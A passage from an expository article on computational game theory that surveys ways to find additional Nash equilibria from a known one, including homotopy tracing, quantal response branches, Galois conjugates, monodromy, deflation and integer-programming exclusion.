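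*Homotopy methods to compute equilibria in game theory* (Herings and Peeters, 2006) describes all the curves that can occur for almost every game and prior. Exactly one curve starts at *t* = 0, and it ends at an equilibrium of the original game. Every other curve with endpoints joins two equilibria of the original game. There may also be closed loops, which never reach *t* = 1.

This gives a practical way to use a known equilibrium to find others. We choose a prior and run the procedure normally. If it ends at a different equilibrium, we have a second one. We can then start at the known equilibrium, with *t* = 1 and the same prior, and follow its curve backwards. This curve cannot lead to *t* = 0, because the only curve that does ends at the second equilibrium, so it must lead to a third.

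In the coordination game without a bonus, suppose we know that both playing strategy 1 is an equilibrium, and take a prior in which both are certain to play strategy 2. A normal run ends with both playing strategy 2. If we instead start at the known equilibrium and go backwards, *t* falls from 1 to 1/2, where the two strategies tie. Then *t* rises again, and the players choose strategy 1 with probability 1/(2*t*). This probability falls to 1/2 at *t* = 1, which gives the mixed equilibrium. *Starting the solver at some equilibrium*, a tutorial for the stochastic game solver sgamesolver, uses the same approach to get from a pure equilibrium of a stag hunt to the mixed one.

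The prior must not be the known equilibrium. A strict equilibrium is the only best response to itself at every *t*, so the procedure would stay there.

Trying many priors and always running forwards is less effective. According to the sgamesolver tutorial *Log Tracing*, this generally misses unstable equilibria, because each may be reached from only one prior. Balthasar showed that some generic two-player games even have an equilibrium of index +1 that the procedure misses from all but exceptional priors. Such an equilibrium must be mixed, since any prior close enough to a strict equilibrium leads straight to it.

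In a two-player game the tracing path is made of straight pieces, and an algorithm by van den Elzen and Talman follows it exactly by pivoting. With more players the pieces are curved, and they meet at kinks where a strategy enters or leaves the mix. Herings and Peeters smooth out the kinks by giving each strategy a single variable. When the variable is positive, its square is the strategy's probability, and when it is negative, its square is the amount by which the strategy's payoff falls short of the best. Gambit added this method in September 2026, according to the changelog on the Gambit Project's *Install* page.

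### The quantal response curve

In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, players make mistakes but choose better strategies more often. In the logit version, the probability of a strategy with expected payoff *u* is proportional to e^(λ*u*), where λ measures how sensitive the players are to payoffs. At λ = 0 they choose uniformly at random, and as λ grows without limit their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. For almost every game, a single curve leads from uniform play to one Nash equilibrium, and Kontogiannis and colleagues point out that this equilibrium must have index +1.

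This curve reaches the original game only in the limit, so it can't pass through that game and continue to another equilibrium. The starting point is also fixed, so running the program again gives the same equilibrium. In a symmetric 2 × 2 coordination game, this is the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, whose strategy does better against an opponent who chooses by tossing a fair coin. Turocy proved a result of this kind in *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* (2005).

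Other equilibria lie on separate branches. Turocy notes that a program could use these branches too, but that they are hard to find. A known regular equilibrium helps, because there is a quantal response equilibrium close to it for every sufficiently large λ.

Suppose the coordination game pays 0.1 extra for strategy 1. It then has three equilibria, in which both players choose strategy 1 with probability 1, 0.45 or 0. The main curve starts at probability 1/2 and leads to the equilibrium at 1. A separate branch, which exists only for λ above about 2.74, joins the other two equilibria. If we follow this branch from near the equilibrium where both play strategy 2, λ falls until the probability of strategy 1 reaches about 0.24, then rises again as the probability approaches 0.45.

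If we remove the extra 0.1, the branches meet at λ = 2, where both players choose each action with probability 1/2. A program that continues straight through this point stays at the mixed equilibrium, whose index is −1.

Something similar happened in Turocy's run on the game with nine equilibria. Players 1 and 2 played each strategy with probability 1/2 throughout, and the program ended at the equilibrium where they do so and player 3 uses the first strategy. That equilibrium has index −1, and an ordinary curve should not be able to end at such an equilibrium. A calculation with the payoffs shows that the curve forks at about λ = 0.6, and the program had continued along the symmetric branch.

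Forks have also caused errors. AndresFerCervell's *Fix #492*, a repair under discussion in May 2026, addresses a bug in which Gambit stalled at a fork and wrongly reported the point it had reached as a Nash equilibrium. It lists this game among seven previously failing cases in a test suite of 196. According to the Gambit Project changelog, the next version will report the forks it finds and the small changes it makes to get past them.

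### When the program leaves the curve

With two players, the global Newton method can jump exactly from corner to corner. With more players, it has to take small steps along a curve, and errors build up. The usual remedy is to predict the next point from the direction of the curve, then correct it with Newton's method. If two branches run close together, the correction can land on the wrong branch.

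When this is not enough, Govindan and Wilson's method uses a more drastic correction, which they call a "wobble". It changes the bonuses so that the current point is exactly an equilibrium of the new game. Blum and colleagues explain that this removes the error at once, but the method is then no longer guaranteed to finish. In practice the program occasionally cycles.

A jump may help someone looking for more equilibria, because the new branch may lead to one that the old branch would not. We can still use Nash's test to check whatever the program finds. But after a jump we can no longer say which equilibria lie on the same curve, or that the curve contains no others. In the global Newton method, the indices provide a partial check for jumps. If two successive crossings have the same index, the program has either jumped or missed a crossing between them.

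An equilibrium that is not isolated causes a different problem. Turocy also tried a 2 × 2 × 2 game with a continuous curve of equilibria. The global Newton method stopped because of numerical error when λ was about 0.00002, just before it reached the original game. The quantal response program approached one equilibrium on the curve but gave no warning that this equilibrium was not isolated.

### The Herings–Peeters algorithm for all equilibria

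None of these methods is guaranteed to find every equilibrium, but they often find different ones, so Turocy (2010), in *Software for Solving Noncooperative Strategic Form Games*, recommends combining them. He suggests that this may be the easiest practical way to check whether an equilibrium is unique. If all the methods found only the same equilibrium, that would be evidence that it is unique, but not proof.

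In 2005, Herings and Peeters published an algorithm that finds all the equilibria of almost every game with any number of players. It goes through the possible supports one at a time. For each, it finds every solution of the indifference equations, then discards those with negative probabilities or with an unused strategy that would give a higher payoff. To find the solutions it also uses a homotopy, but between systems of polynomial equations, with complex numbers allowed. As the parameter changes, a system with known solutions becomes the indifference equations, and the program follows all of the known solutions instead of just one.

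Knowing one equilibrium saves this algorithm very little work. The algorithm must still search that equilibrium's support, because with three or more players the same support may have another equilibrium. The main obstacle is the number of supports. Three players with six strategies each have 63³, or about 250,000, combinations of supports, although Turocy notes that quick checks rule out many of them and that separate computers can work on the rest.

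An older Gambit program that also works support by support did not finish even on the small game with nine equilibria. It found the seven that are not totally mixed, then got stuck on the full support, where the other two are, and Turocy stopped it.

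## Using algebra when there are three or more players

Once we have chosen the supports in a two-player game, the indifference equations are linear and normally have one solution or none. With three or more players they are polynomial equations and can have many solutions. If we know one solution, we can look for others in two algebraic ways. We can replace irrational numbers in it with their conjugates, for example √2 with −√2. Or we can change the payoffs along a loop through the complex numbers, follow the solution, and see whether it has turned into a different one when the payoffs return to their original values.

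### Solutions that are not equilibria

If we guess the support of every player and solve the indifference equations, every equilibrium with these supports is among the solutions, but not every solution is an equilibrium. Some solutions contain complex numbers. Others are real but contain negative numbers, and *Finding All Nash Equilibria of a Finite Game Using Polynomial Algebra* calls these quasiequilibria. Even a solution made of valid probabilities may not be an equilibrium, because the equations don't rule out that a player could earn more from an unused strategy.

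In Example B, suppose player 3 always chooses In and the other two mix. The equations then require each of those two to choose In with probability 3/4. Their choices therefore differ with probability 3/8, so player 3 earns −1/2 from In and would do better choosing Out.

Solving the equations for all 27 combinations of supports in Example B gives 16 solutions. Eight are combinations of pure strategies, six have two players mixing, and two have all three mixing. Nine of the 16 are equilibria, and Vidunas (2014), in *Counting derangements and Nash equilibria*, explains why a 2 × 2 × 2 game normally cannot have more. A player who does not mix could use either of two pure strategies, and normally only one is a best response. So at most four of the eight pure combinations and at most three of the six solutions with two players mixing can be equilibria.

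### Counting the solutions for one support

For a given support, almost all payoffs give the same number of solutions if we count complex ones. McKelvey and McLennan worked out this number.

Each indifference equation compares two strategies of one player. It contains only the other players' probabilities and is linear in each of those players' probabilities. A player who uses *m* strategies has *m* − 1 such equations and *m* − 1 free probabilities, because the probabilities add up to 1. The number of solutions equals the number of ways to assign each equation to a player other than the one whose strategies it compares, so that each player receives as many equations as they have free probabilities.

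If every player uses two strategies, each has one equation and one free probability. The assignments are then *derangements*, permutations that leave nothing in its original place. The number of derangements of *n* objects, written !*n*, is the whole number nearest to *n*!/e.

| Players | Strategies that each player uses | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 2 | 44 |
| 10 | 2 | 1,334,961 |
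| 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 2,252 |

With two players, the same rule gives one solution if the supports have equal size and none otherwise.

These numbers are also the maximum numbers of totally mixed equilibria when all equilibria are regular, because McKelvey and McLennan found payoffs for which every solution is an equilibrium. *A parametric representation of totally mixed Nash equilibria*, by Jeronimo, Perrucci and Sabia, gives conditions under which a game reaches the maximum. The paper treats the payoffs as parameters and computes a single description of the totally mixed equilibria that applies to generic games of a given size.

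### The method of Gandhi and Chatterji

Replacing √2 with −√2 throughout a true equation with rational coefficients gives another true equation. For example, (1 + √2)² = 3 + 2√2 becomes (1 − √2)² = 3 − 2√2. So if the payoffs are whole numbers, the same replacement turns one solution of the indifference equations into another. The new solution may not be an equilibrium, because the replacement does not always preserve the inequalities that an equilibrium must satisfy. For instance, 1 + √2 is positive, but 1 − √2 is negative.

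More complicated irrational numbers need a more general rule. The *minimal polynomial* of a number is the polynomial of lowest degree with whole-number coefficients that has the number as a root, ignoring common factors of the coefficients. The roots of this polynomial are the number's *conjugates*. The *Galois group* consists of the rearrangements of the roots that keep true every polynomial equation with rational coefficients that holds between them. For √2, there are two such rearrangements: leaving both roots in place and exchanging √2 and −√2.

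Gandhi and Chatterji use these ideas as follows.

1. Find one irrational solution numerically. They use Newton's method, starting from a guess such as all zeros. If it arrives at a rational solution, they divide that solution out of the equations and start again. Someone who already has an irrational equilibrium can skip this step.
2. Compute the solution precisely enough to recover the minimal polynomial of each probability, using an algorithm by Kannan, Lenstra and Lovász. The number of binary digits this takes grows roughly as the square of the polynomial's degree.
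3. Apply the Galois group to the known solution, which produces its conjugates.
4. Apply Nash's test to each new solution and discard those that are not equilibria.

They try this on a 2 × 2 × 2 game. Newton's method gives probabilities of about 0.728, 0.359 and 0.472 for the players' first strategies. The minimal polynomials are 5*x*² − 16*x* + 9, *y*² + 8*y* − 3 and 5*z*² + 4*z* − 3, so the exact probabilities are (8 − √19)/5, −4 + √19 and (−2 + √19)/5. Changing the sign of √19 gives about 2.47, −8.36 and −1.27, which the method discards because they are not probabilities. The game therefore has only one equilibrium.

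The sign has to change in all three probabilities at once, because changing it in only one does not give a solution. Chatterji and Gandhi describe the third step with a separate group for each unknown, which would also produce combinations in which only some of the signs change.

### Trying the method on Example B

Suppose we know the equilibrium of Example B in which everyone chooses In with probability about 0.146447. With a few more digits, we can recover the probability's minimal polynomial, 8*p*² − 8*p* + 1, and its exact value, 1/2 − √2/4. Replacing √2 with −√2 gives 1/2 + √2/4, the corresponding probability in the other totally mixed equilibrium.

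The replacement cannot lead to any of the other seven equilibria, because their probabilities are all rational (0, 1/4 or 1). Starting from one of those seven only gives the same equilibrium back, since a rational number's only conjugate is itself.

We can also find the other root without using √2. The roots of a quadratic add up to a number that we can read off the coefficients. Here that number is 1, so the other root is 1 − 0.146447. The indifference equations of a 2 × 2 × 2 game normally reduce to a quadratic, so if we know one solution with full support, we can find the other by subtracting the known root from the sum. This works even when both roots are rational.

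### The class of games and the claim

Example B lies outside the class of games for which Gandhi and Chatterji claim to answer McKelvey and McLennan's question. In that class, payoffs are whole numbers and every equilibrium probability is irrational, so every equilibrium is totally mixed and there is only one support to search.

With three players who have two strategies each, the claim is true but nearly trivial. Gandhi and Chatterji assume that the number of equilibria is finite and odd. All the equilibria are totally mixed, and the full support has at most two isolated solutions, so there can be only one equilibrium. Any second solution that the method computes is therefore not an equilibrium and has to be discarded. The worked examples in both papers are games of this size.

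In larger games a member of the class might have several equilibria, but the proof that the method finds them all has a gap. It assumes that a polynomial cannot be factored once its rational roots have been removed. The polynomial (2*x*² − 1)(3*x*² − 1) has no rational roots but still has two factors. Its positive roots are 1/√2 and 1/√3, and no rearrangement in the Galois group takes one to the other. If player 1 used the probability 1/√2 in one equilibrium of a game and 1/√3 in another, the method could not find either equilibrium from the other.

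Chatterji and Gandhi extend the class to rational payoffs. This makes little difference, because multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a common denominator turns them into integers without changing the equilibria. They also point out that the class contains no two-player games, since the equations for two players are linear.

In their second paper, Gandhi and Chatterji find the first solution with a *Gröbner basis* instead of Newton's method. A Gröbner basis here is an equivalent system of equations in which one equation has a single unknown. Solving that equation and substituting the result into the others gives the remaining unknowns in turn. The time needed to compute such a basis can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. Gandhi and Chatterji also need a Gröbner basis to check whether a game belongs to their class. Once we have the basis, we can find every solution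 by substituting all the roots of the single-unknown equation instead of just one, so we no longer need the Galois group.

### Knowing the Galois group is not enough

Both papers assume that the Galois group is known. Chatterji and Gandhi defend this assumption on the grounds that a few rearrangements can generate a very large group, so a program does not have to list every member. But even with a complete description of the group, we may not be able to find the values of the other roots.

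For some polynomials, knowing one root helps to find the rest. If *x* is a root of *x*³ − 3*x* + 1, then *x*² − 2 is another root, and applying the same formula again gives the third. But *x*³ − 2 has one real root, the cube root of 2, and two roots that are not real. Adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing real numbers always gives real numbers, so no such formula leads from the real root to the others.

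The Galois group of *x*³ − 2 contains all six rearrangements of the three roots. A group that contains every rearrangement is a *full symmetric group*. When a polynomial of degree *d* has this group, dividing out a known root leaves a polynomial of degree *d* − 1 that does not factor, even if we allow coefficients built from the known root. If *d* is at least 3, we therefore cannot get any other root from the known one with ordinary arithmetic, and we have to solve for the others. The instructions "exchange the first two roots" and "move every root one place along" are enough to describe the group, and they are the same for every polynomial of that degree with this group, whatever its roots are.

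This is also the usual case. *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2026) proves that with *n* ≥ 4 players who have two strategies each, the Galois group of the system of indifference equations is the full symmetric group on its !*n* solutions when the payoffs are independent variables. The group stays the same when rational numbers are substituted for the payoffs, except in special cases. Example B was easy because a game of its size has only two solutions, and one root of a quadratic always gives the other.

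Part of the method still works without the group. Given enough digits of one irrational equilibrium, we can recover the minimal polynomial of one player's probability and find all its roots with an ordinary numerical program. We can use the same digits to look for formulas that express the other players' probabilities in terms of this one. This avoids computing a Gröbner basis, but it is practical only if the polynomial's degree is small. For ten players with two strategies each, the degree can be 1,334,961, and the number of binary digits required is on the order of its square, which is more than a trillion.

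### Games where the other solutions are useless

The conjugates may also lead nowhere. *Nash Equilibria with Irradical Probabilities* gives a four-player game with two strategies per player, payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, and a single equilibrium. Player 4's probability of the first strategy is a root of

5*z*⁶ − 44*z*⁵ + 143*z*⁴ − 163*z*³ + 85*z*² − 21*z* + 2.

There are six solutions instead of the usual nine, because the payoffs make several terms drop out of the equations. Four of the six roots are complex. The real ones are about 0.320, which gives the equilibrium, and about 0.423, which doesn't give one because player 3 would have to use the first strategy with probability 1.35. The Galois group is the full symmetric group on the six roots, so no formula made of whole numbers, ordinary arithmetic and roots of any order gives the equilibrium probabilities exactly. By contrast, every 2 × 2 ×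 2 game with whole-number payoffs has an equilibrium whose probabilities can be written with no roots other than square roots.

Orzech and Rinard show that this can happen with the largest possible number of conjugates. They prove that for every *n* ≥ 4 there is an *n*-player game with two strategies per player, whole-number payoffs and a single equilibrium, which is totally mixed. Each probability in that equilibrium has !*n* conjugates, counting itself, and the Galois group is the full symmetric group. With four players, each probability has nine conjugates, and the other eight all belong to solutions that are not equilibria. With five players, the same is true of the other 43.

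The proof begins with a game in which each player except the last wants to match the next player's choice, and the last player wants to differ from the first. The only equilibrium is for everyone to toss a fair coin. A small enough change in the payoffs leaves a single, totally mixed equilibrium. Orzech and Rinard then show that some of these slightly changed games have rational payoffs and the full symmetric group, and they multiply the payoffs to make them whole numbers. (ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the proof, which they checked and wrote out in full.)

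These games belong to Gandhi and Chatterji's class. Someone who knows this can prove that the known equilibrium is unique by computing all its conjugates and discarding them. Just writing down the minimal polynomial takes !*n* + 1 numbers, because none of its coefficients is zero.

### Carrying a solution round a loop

We can also rearrange the solutions by varying the payoffs. In the modified Example B, where the loss *k* is variable, each player's number is 1 − 2 × (probability of In). A player is indifferent when the product of the other two players' numbers is *r* = (*k* − 1)/(*k* + 1). In a totally mixed solution, the three numbers are therefore all √*r* or all −√*r*. In the original game, *k* = 3 and *r* = 1/2.

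The two solutions stay separate when payoffs are real, unless *r* falls to 0, where they meet. If we allow complex payoffs, *r* can go round 0 instead. Suppose *r* starts at 1/2 and travels once round the circle of radius 1/2 centred on 0. Its square root turns half as fast, so it has made only half a turn when *r* returns to 1/2.

| *r* | *k* | Each player's number | Each player's "probability" of In |
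|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.707 | 0.146 |
| *i*/2 | 0.6 + 0.8*i* | 0.5 + 0.5*i* | 0.25 − 0.25*i* |
| −1/2 | 1/3 | 0.707*i* | 0.5 − 0.354*i* |
| −*i*/2 | 0.6 − 0.8*i* | −0.5 + 0.5*i* | 0.75 − 0.25*i* |
| 1/2 | 3 | −0.707 | 0.854 |

The payoffs are again those of Example B, but the solution is now the other totally mixed equilibrium. The intermediate rows do not describe anything players could do, but only the last row matters.

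This effect is called *monodromy*. The loop exchanged √2 and −√2, and we did not need to know a Galois group or an exact formula for the equilibrium. A program can do the same for larger games by following the solution in small steps. It then follows every solution it has found around more loops until it finds no new solutions.

### Why loops can reach every solution

The method can find every solution only if the loops can take any solution to any other, which means that the group of rearrangements they produce is *transitive*. It is transitive here because the indifference equations are linear in the payoffs, so for any probabilities we choose, we can find payoffs that make them a solution. We can start with the game and one of its solutions, gradually change the probabilities into those of another solution, and adjust the payoffs to fit. Returning the payoffs to their original values then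 completes a loop that takes the first solution to the second.

The path must avoid games where solutions merge, because a program could not determine which solution to follow from there. With real payoffs, these games can separate one region from another. With complex payoffs, they satisfy one complex equation, which is equivalent to two real ones, so a path can go round them as a path in the plane can go round a point.

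In *Solving polynomial systems via homotopy continuation and monodromy* (2018), Duff, Hill and colleagues turned this into a general program for solving polynomial equations. One of their tests was a game with three players and three strategies each, whose 81 payoffs served as the parameters. The game's totally mixed equilibria are solutions of six equations in six unknowns. These equations have 10 solutions, matching the table of counts. They also used this game to show that a separate calculation can prove that each numerical result is close to a true solution.

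Their program chooses a few random games and several routes between them, then carries each known solution along the routes it has not yet taken. For example, if there are two games with three routes between them, a solution of the first game may lead to a solution of the second by one route and come back by another as a new solution of the first. Because the program uses the same routes for all the solutions, it follows fewer paths than it would if it made a new loop each time.

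Only a few loops are likely to be necessary. Duff and colleagues calculate what would happen if each loop rearranged the solutions at random. With 10 solutions, two loops would connect them all with a probability of about 88%, three with about 99% and four with about 99.9%. Real loops are not completely random, and some of the tests Duff and colleagues ran with few loops succeeded less often than this model predicts. The full symmetric group prevents us from writing the other solutions in terms of the known one, but it causes no difficulty for this method.

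### When to stop

Even if one loop finds nothing new, another may, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. For games, the counting rule provides one. With three players who have three strategies each, the program can stop once it has 10 different solutions, because no totally mixed equilibria then remain to be found. When the Lemke–Howson algorithm returned only to equilibria already on the list, that did not show that the list was complete.

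The count applies to almost all payoffs, but a particular game may have fewer solutions, like the four-player game with six instead of nine. A search that stops only after finding nine would never end. The usual remedy is to find all the solutions of a random game of the same size and then follow them as its payoffs change to those of the actual game. Some solutions may go off to infinity or merge as the payoffs reach their final values.

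When the number of solutions isn't known, Duff and colleagues stop after a fixed number of unsuccessful attempts to find another, normally ten. This doesn't prove that they have found them all. A stricter check, called the trace test, can confirm that a list of solutions is complete, but it may need many additional points. For one system from chemistry with four solutions, it needed eleven more.

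Knowing an equilibrium saves this method very little work, because the program can make its own starting point by choosing the probabilities at random and then solving linear equations for payoffs that fit them. If the actual game has no merged or missing solutions, someone who knows a totally mixed equilibrium can start the loops there and skip the final step of moving the solutions from a random game to the actual one.

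### Each support needs its own run

A loop cannot lead from one support to another. If the known equilibrium leaves a strategy unused, that strategy's probability starts at zero, and the equations keep it at zero throughout the loop. The homotopies of the previous section could change supports because an unused strategy entered the mix when it tied for best. This cannot happen when the payoffs are complex, because complex numbers have no order from smaller to larger, so the strategies cannot be ranked.

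In Example B, loops that start from one totally mixed equilibrium therefore lead only to the other one, as replacing √2 did. A game with three players and three strategies each has 64 combinations of supports in which all three players mix, because each player has four sets of two or more strategies. For almost all payoffs, the rule that gives 10 solutions for the full support gives 154 in total for the 64 combinations. Each combination needs its own run, and a known equilibrium can provide the starting point for only one.

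## Excluding the known equilibrium and searching again

The methods so far start at the known equilibrium and follow a path from it. Another approach is to change the problem so that the known equilibrium is no longer a solution, then run an ordinary solver again. This doesn't require a path from the known equilibrium to the new one, so it might find equilibria that Lemke–Howson paths miss.

### Dividing out a known solution

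In the totally mixed equilibria of Example B, all three players have the same number *a*, which satisfies 2*a*² − 1 = 0. Newton's method repeatedly replaces a curve with its tangent line and moves to where the line crosses zero. Starting from *a* = 1, it always goes to 0.75, then 0.7083, then 0.7071.

Dividing 2*a*² − 1 by *a* − *r*, where *r* is this root, leaves 2(*a* + *r*), whose only root is −*r*. Starting again from *a* = 1, Newton's method now reaches the other totally mixed equilibrium, *a* = −0.7071, in one step.

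This technique is called *deflation*. Wilkinson used it for polynomials, and in 1971 Brown and Gearhart extended it to systems of equations by dividing by the distance to the known solution. Farrell, Croci and Surowiec (2019), in *Deflation for semismooth equations*, instead multiply every equation by

1/‖*z* − *r*‖ᵖ + 1,

where *z* is the current point, ‖*z* − *r*‖ is its distance from the known solution *r*, and the power *p* is usually 1 or 2. If the Jacobian is nonsingular at *r*, the size of the original equations' left-hand sides shrinks in proportion to the distance as *z* approaches *r*. The first term of the factor grows at least as fast as they shrink, so the product stays away from zero and Newton's method cannot converge to *r*. The factor itself is never zero, so all the other solutions remain and no new ones appear. With several known solutions, we multiply by one factor for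 each.

The added 1, called the *shift*, keeps the factor from tending to zero far from *r*. Without it, a solver may head towards infinity and report a false solution. Example B does not need the shift, and with it (and *p* = 1) Newton's method takes six steps instead of one, overshooting to −2.71 on the way. A two-player game needs the shift more because its equations grow only linearly, so dividing them by the square of the distance from *r* makes them tend to zero.

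In *Global Optimization Techniques for Mixed Complementarity Problems* (1998), Kanzow used deflation factors without a shift to help a solver escape points where it was stuck. Farrell and colleagues suspect that the missing shift explains why Kanzow found deflation unreliable on larger problems. On their own small test problems, deflation found further solutions only with the shift.

Deflation guarantees that the solver will not return to a known regular solution, but not that it will find another. If we also deflate −*r* in the example, Newton's method fails because no roots are left. In a larger problem, it may fail even when roots remain, because of a poor starting point. Farrell and colleagues know of no condition that guarantees convergence to a further solution.

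### Including the inequalities

The equation 2*a*² − 1 = 0 misses the equilibrium where all three players choose In, because In is then strictly better than Out. To include such equilibria, we can write Nash's test as a *complementarity problem*. Each pure strategy has a probability and a shortfall, the amount by which its payoff is below the best available. Neither may be negative, and at least one must be zero.

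The Fischer–Burmeister function turns this condition into an equation:

φ(*s*, *t*) = √(*s*² + *t*²) − *s* − *t*.

It is zero exactly when *s* and *t* are both nonnegative and at least one is zero. We therefore get one equation for each pure strategy, and can deflate the whole system.

The difficulty is that φ has a corner at (0, 0), where it has no derivative. An equilibrium with an unused best response is at such a corner. *A bi-convex optimization problem to compute Nash equilibrium in n-player games* (2015) includes an extreme case, a 3 × 3 game in which both players choosing strategy 3 is an equilibrium. At that equilibrium, all three strategies earn each player 1, so φ is at its corner for each of the four unused strategies. *Semismooth* versions of Newton's method handle corners with a generalized derivative.

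Croci and Farrell (2015), in *Distinct Solutions of Finite-Dimensional Complementarity Problems*, argued that the ordinary factor is not enough for complementarity problems. Their example has two unknowns, *x* and *y*, with shortfalls *y* + *y*² and *x* + *y* + 1. After we deflate the solution (1, 0), a solver can still approach it along the line *y* = 0. But every point on that line with *x* ≥ 0 is also a solution, so (1, 0) is not isolated, and multiplying by a factor cannot remove the solutions next to it.

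Their remedy also adds a positive amount to every unknown when the solver is within a small distance, usually 10⁻⁶, of the deflated solution. The amount rises from zero at the edge of this region to 1 at the solution. This keeps the solver away but also removes any other solutions in the region.

The later paper by Farrell and colleagues proves that the ordinary factor does work if the generalized derivative stays invertible near the known solution and its inverse stays bounded. Both conditions hold at every equilibrium of a nondegenerate two-player game, because there are no unused best responses and the indifference equations are nonsingular.

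### Tests on games

Both deflation papers use a 2 × 2 game that Aggarwal published in 1973 as a counterexample to a conjecture that a modified Lemke–Howson algorithm would find every equilibrium. The numbers in the game are losses, which the players want to minimize.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 30, 30 | 20, 10 |
| **Row 2** | 10, 20 | 25, 25 |

The equilibria are (Row 1, Column 2), (Row 2, Column 1) and one in which each player uses their first strategy with probability 1/5. The modified algorithm did not find the mixed equilibrium.

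Croci and Farrell found all three solutions from a single starting point, in 8, 5 and 10 steps. Farrell and colleagues started with all the unknowns at zero and had more difficulty. They first multiplied all the losses by 1/1000, found three solutions in 5, 24 and 26 steps, and then followed each one as they increased the losses back to their original size.

Multiplying the losses by a constant leaves the game unchanged and only rescales the unknowns in these equations, so the solutions are 100 to 160 units apart instead of 0.10 to 0.16. The deflation factor does not adjust to this scale. With *p* = 2, it is about 100 at a distance of 0.1 and almost exactly 1 at a distance of 100. The choice of units can therefore affect whether deflation succeeds.

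This game is also an easy test, because ordinary Lemke–Howson paths reach all three equilibria. The paths for Row 1 join (Row 1, Column 2) to the artificial equilibrium and therefore join the other two equilibria to each other. Example A would be a better test of whether deflation finds equilibria that paths miss, but neither paper uses it.

Farrell and colleagues also tested a model of a market with risk-averse traders and three known equilibria. An established solver had returned the same unstable equilibrium from many starting points. Deflation found all three from one starting point, but only two when *p* was 2 instead of 1, or when the program did not control the length of its steps. Croci and Farrell likewise report that they could find a starting point and settings that worked for each problem with finitely many solutions. Someone who does not know how many equilibria exist cannot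 tell whether their settings are suitable. The index gives a partial check. If we have found only the two pure equilibria of Aggarwal's game, their indices add up to +2 instead of +1, so we know to keep looking.

### Random restarts

The simplest alternative is to leave the problem unchanged and restart the solver from new random points. If the solver has some chance of reaching every equilibrium from a random start, it will eventually find them all, but we cannot tell when it has done so. An equilibrium reached from 1% of starts still has a 37% chance of being missed after 100 attempts.

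In *Computing Nash equilibria through computational intelligence methods*, Pavlidis, Parsopoulos and Vrahatis (2005) compared random restarts with a method related to deflation on six games from Gambit. For every pure strategy, they computed how much a player would gain by switching to it, counting losses as zero. They then minimized the sum of the squares of these gains, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium.

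Each of their nine search methods moves a population of candidate points towards lower values of the function. In one set of runs, they restarted each method without changing the function. In the other, they also divided the function by tanh ‖*z* − *r*‖ for every equilibrium *r* already found, a technique they call *deflection*. The table gives the average number of equilibria found over 30 runs by whichever method did best.

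| Players and strategies | Known equilibria | Restarts per run | Random restarts | With deflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players, 2 each | 3 | 8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 players, 2 each | 5 | 10 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 players, 2 each | 5 | 10 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 players, 2 each | 9 | 15 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| 3 players, 3 each | 13 | 18 | 1.9 | 10.6 |
| 2 players, 4 each | 15 | 20 | 7.0 | 14.3 |

In McKelvey and McLennan's game, which has nine equilibria, no run with random restarts alone found more than five, while some runs with deflection found all nine. Deflection helped most in the games with many equilibria. In the 3 × 3 × 3 game, it reduced the number of function evaluations per equilibrium by a factor of three to twelve for the methods that found an equilibrium in every run. In the game with three equilibria, where random restarts already did well, those methods needed more evaluations with deflection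 than without it.

Deflection did this well even though it does not completely exclude the known equilibria. Near a known equilibrium, the sum of squares is at most proportional to the square of the distance, and tanh of the distance is roughly the distance itself, so the function still tends to zero after the division. But the search must now get much closer to a known equilibrium to count as having found it. Pavlidis and colleagues stopped a search when the function fell below 10⁻⁸, which now requires a distance of roughly 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴. Dividing by a higher power of the distance to the known equilibria would keep the search away from them.

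### Adding constraints and proving that none are left

A failed search proves that no equilibria remain only if the solver checks every possibility. *Global* solvers do this by dividing the search region into parts and ruling out those that cannot contain a solution. Ferris, Dirkse and Meeraus (2002), in *Mathematical Programs with Equilibrium Constraints*, used a global solver on an economic model with three known equilibria. They first found the equilibrium with the lowest sum of prices, then added a constraint requiring a higher sum. Three runs found the three equilibria, and a fourth confirmed that the search region contained no others. They considered this approach unlikely to work for large problems.

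The constraint was convenient because the first run had already shown that no equilibrium had a lower sum. But it would also have removed any other equilibrium with the same sum. In general, we need a constraint that excludes only the known equilibrium.

Integer programming provides such a constraint for nondegenerate two-player games. We give each pure strategy a switch that is 0 or 1. A strategy must have probability zero if its switch is 0 and must be a best response if its switch is 1. Once the switches are set, the remaining conditions are linear, as we saw when describing components. *Mixed-integer programming methods for finding Nash equilibria* (Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer, 2005) studies formulations that combine switches with continuous variables. These can also search for the best equilibrium by some criterion, such as the highest total payoff. Earlier algorithms adapted to do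 this were orders of magnitude slower than the integer programs.

In Example A, let *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃ be the row player's switches and *v*₁, *v*₂ and *v*₃ the column player's. At the equilibrium where both play strategy 3, only *u*₃ and *v*₃ are 1. To exclude it, we require at least one switch to change:

*u*₁ + *u*₂ + (1 − *u*₃) + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + (1 − *v*₃) ≥ 1.

The next run must find one of the other two equilibria. We exclude it in the same way and find the third. After we exclude the third, the solver reports that no solution exists, which proves the list is complete. Unlike a Lemke–Howson path, this method works whichever equilibrium we start with.

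Each new equilibrium adds a constraint, so the naming game with twenty items would need more than a million constraints. Deflation would need just as many factors, but the number of equations would stay the same. The last run is often the hardest, because the solver has to rule out every remaining setting of the switches. Each additional pure strategy doubles the number of settings, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially.

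With three or more players, excluding a support can remove equilibria we have not found. In Example B, it would remove both totally mixed equilibria when we know only one. The solver also has to handle polynomial equations instead of linear ones.

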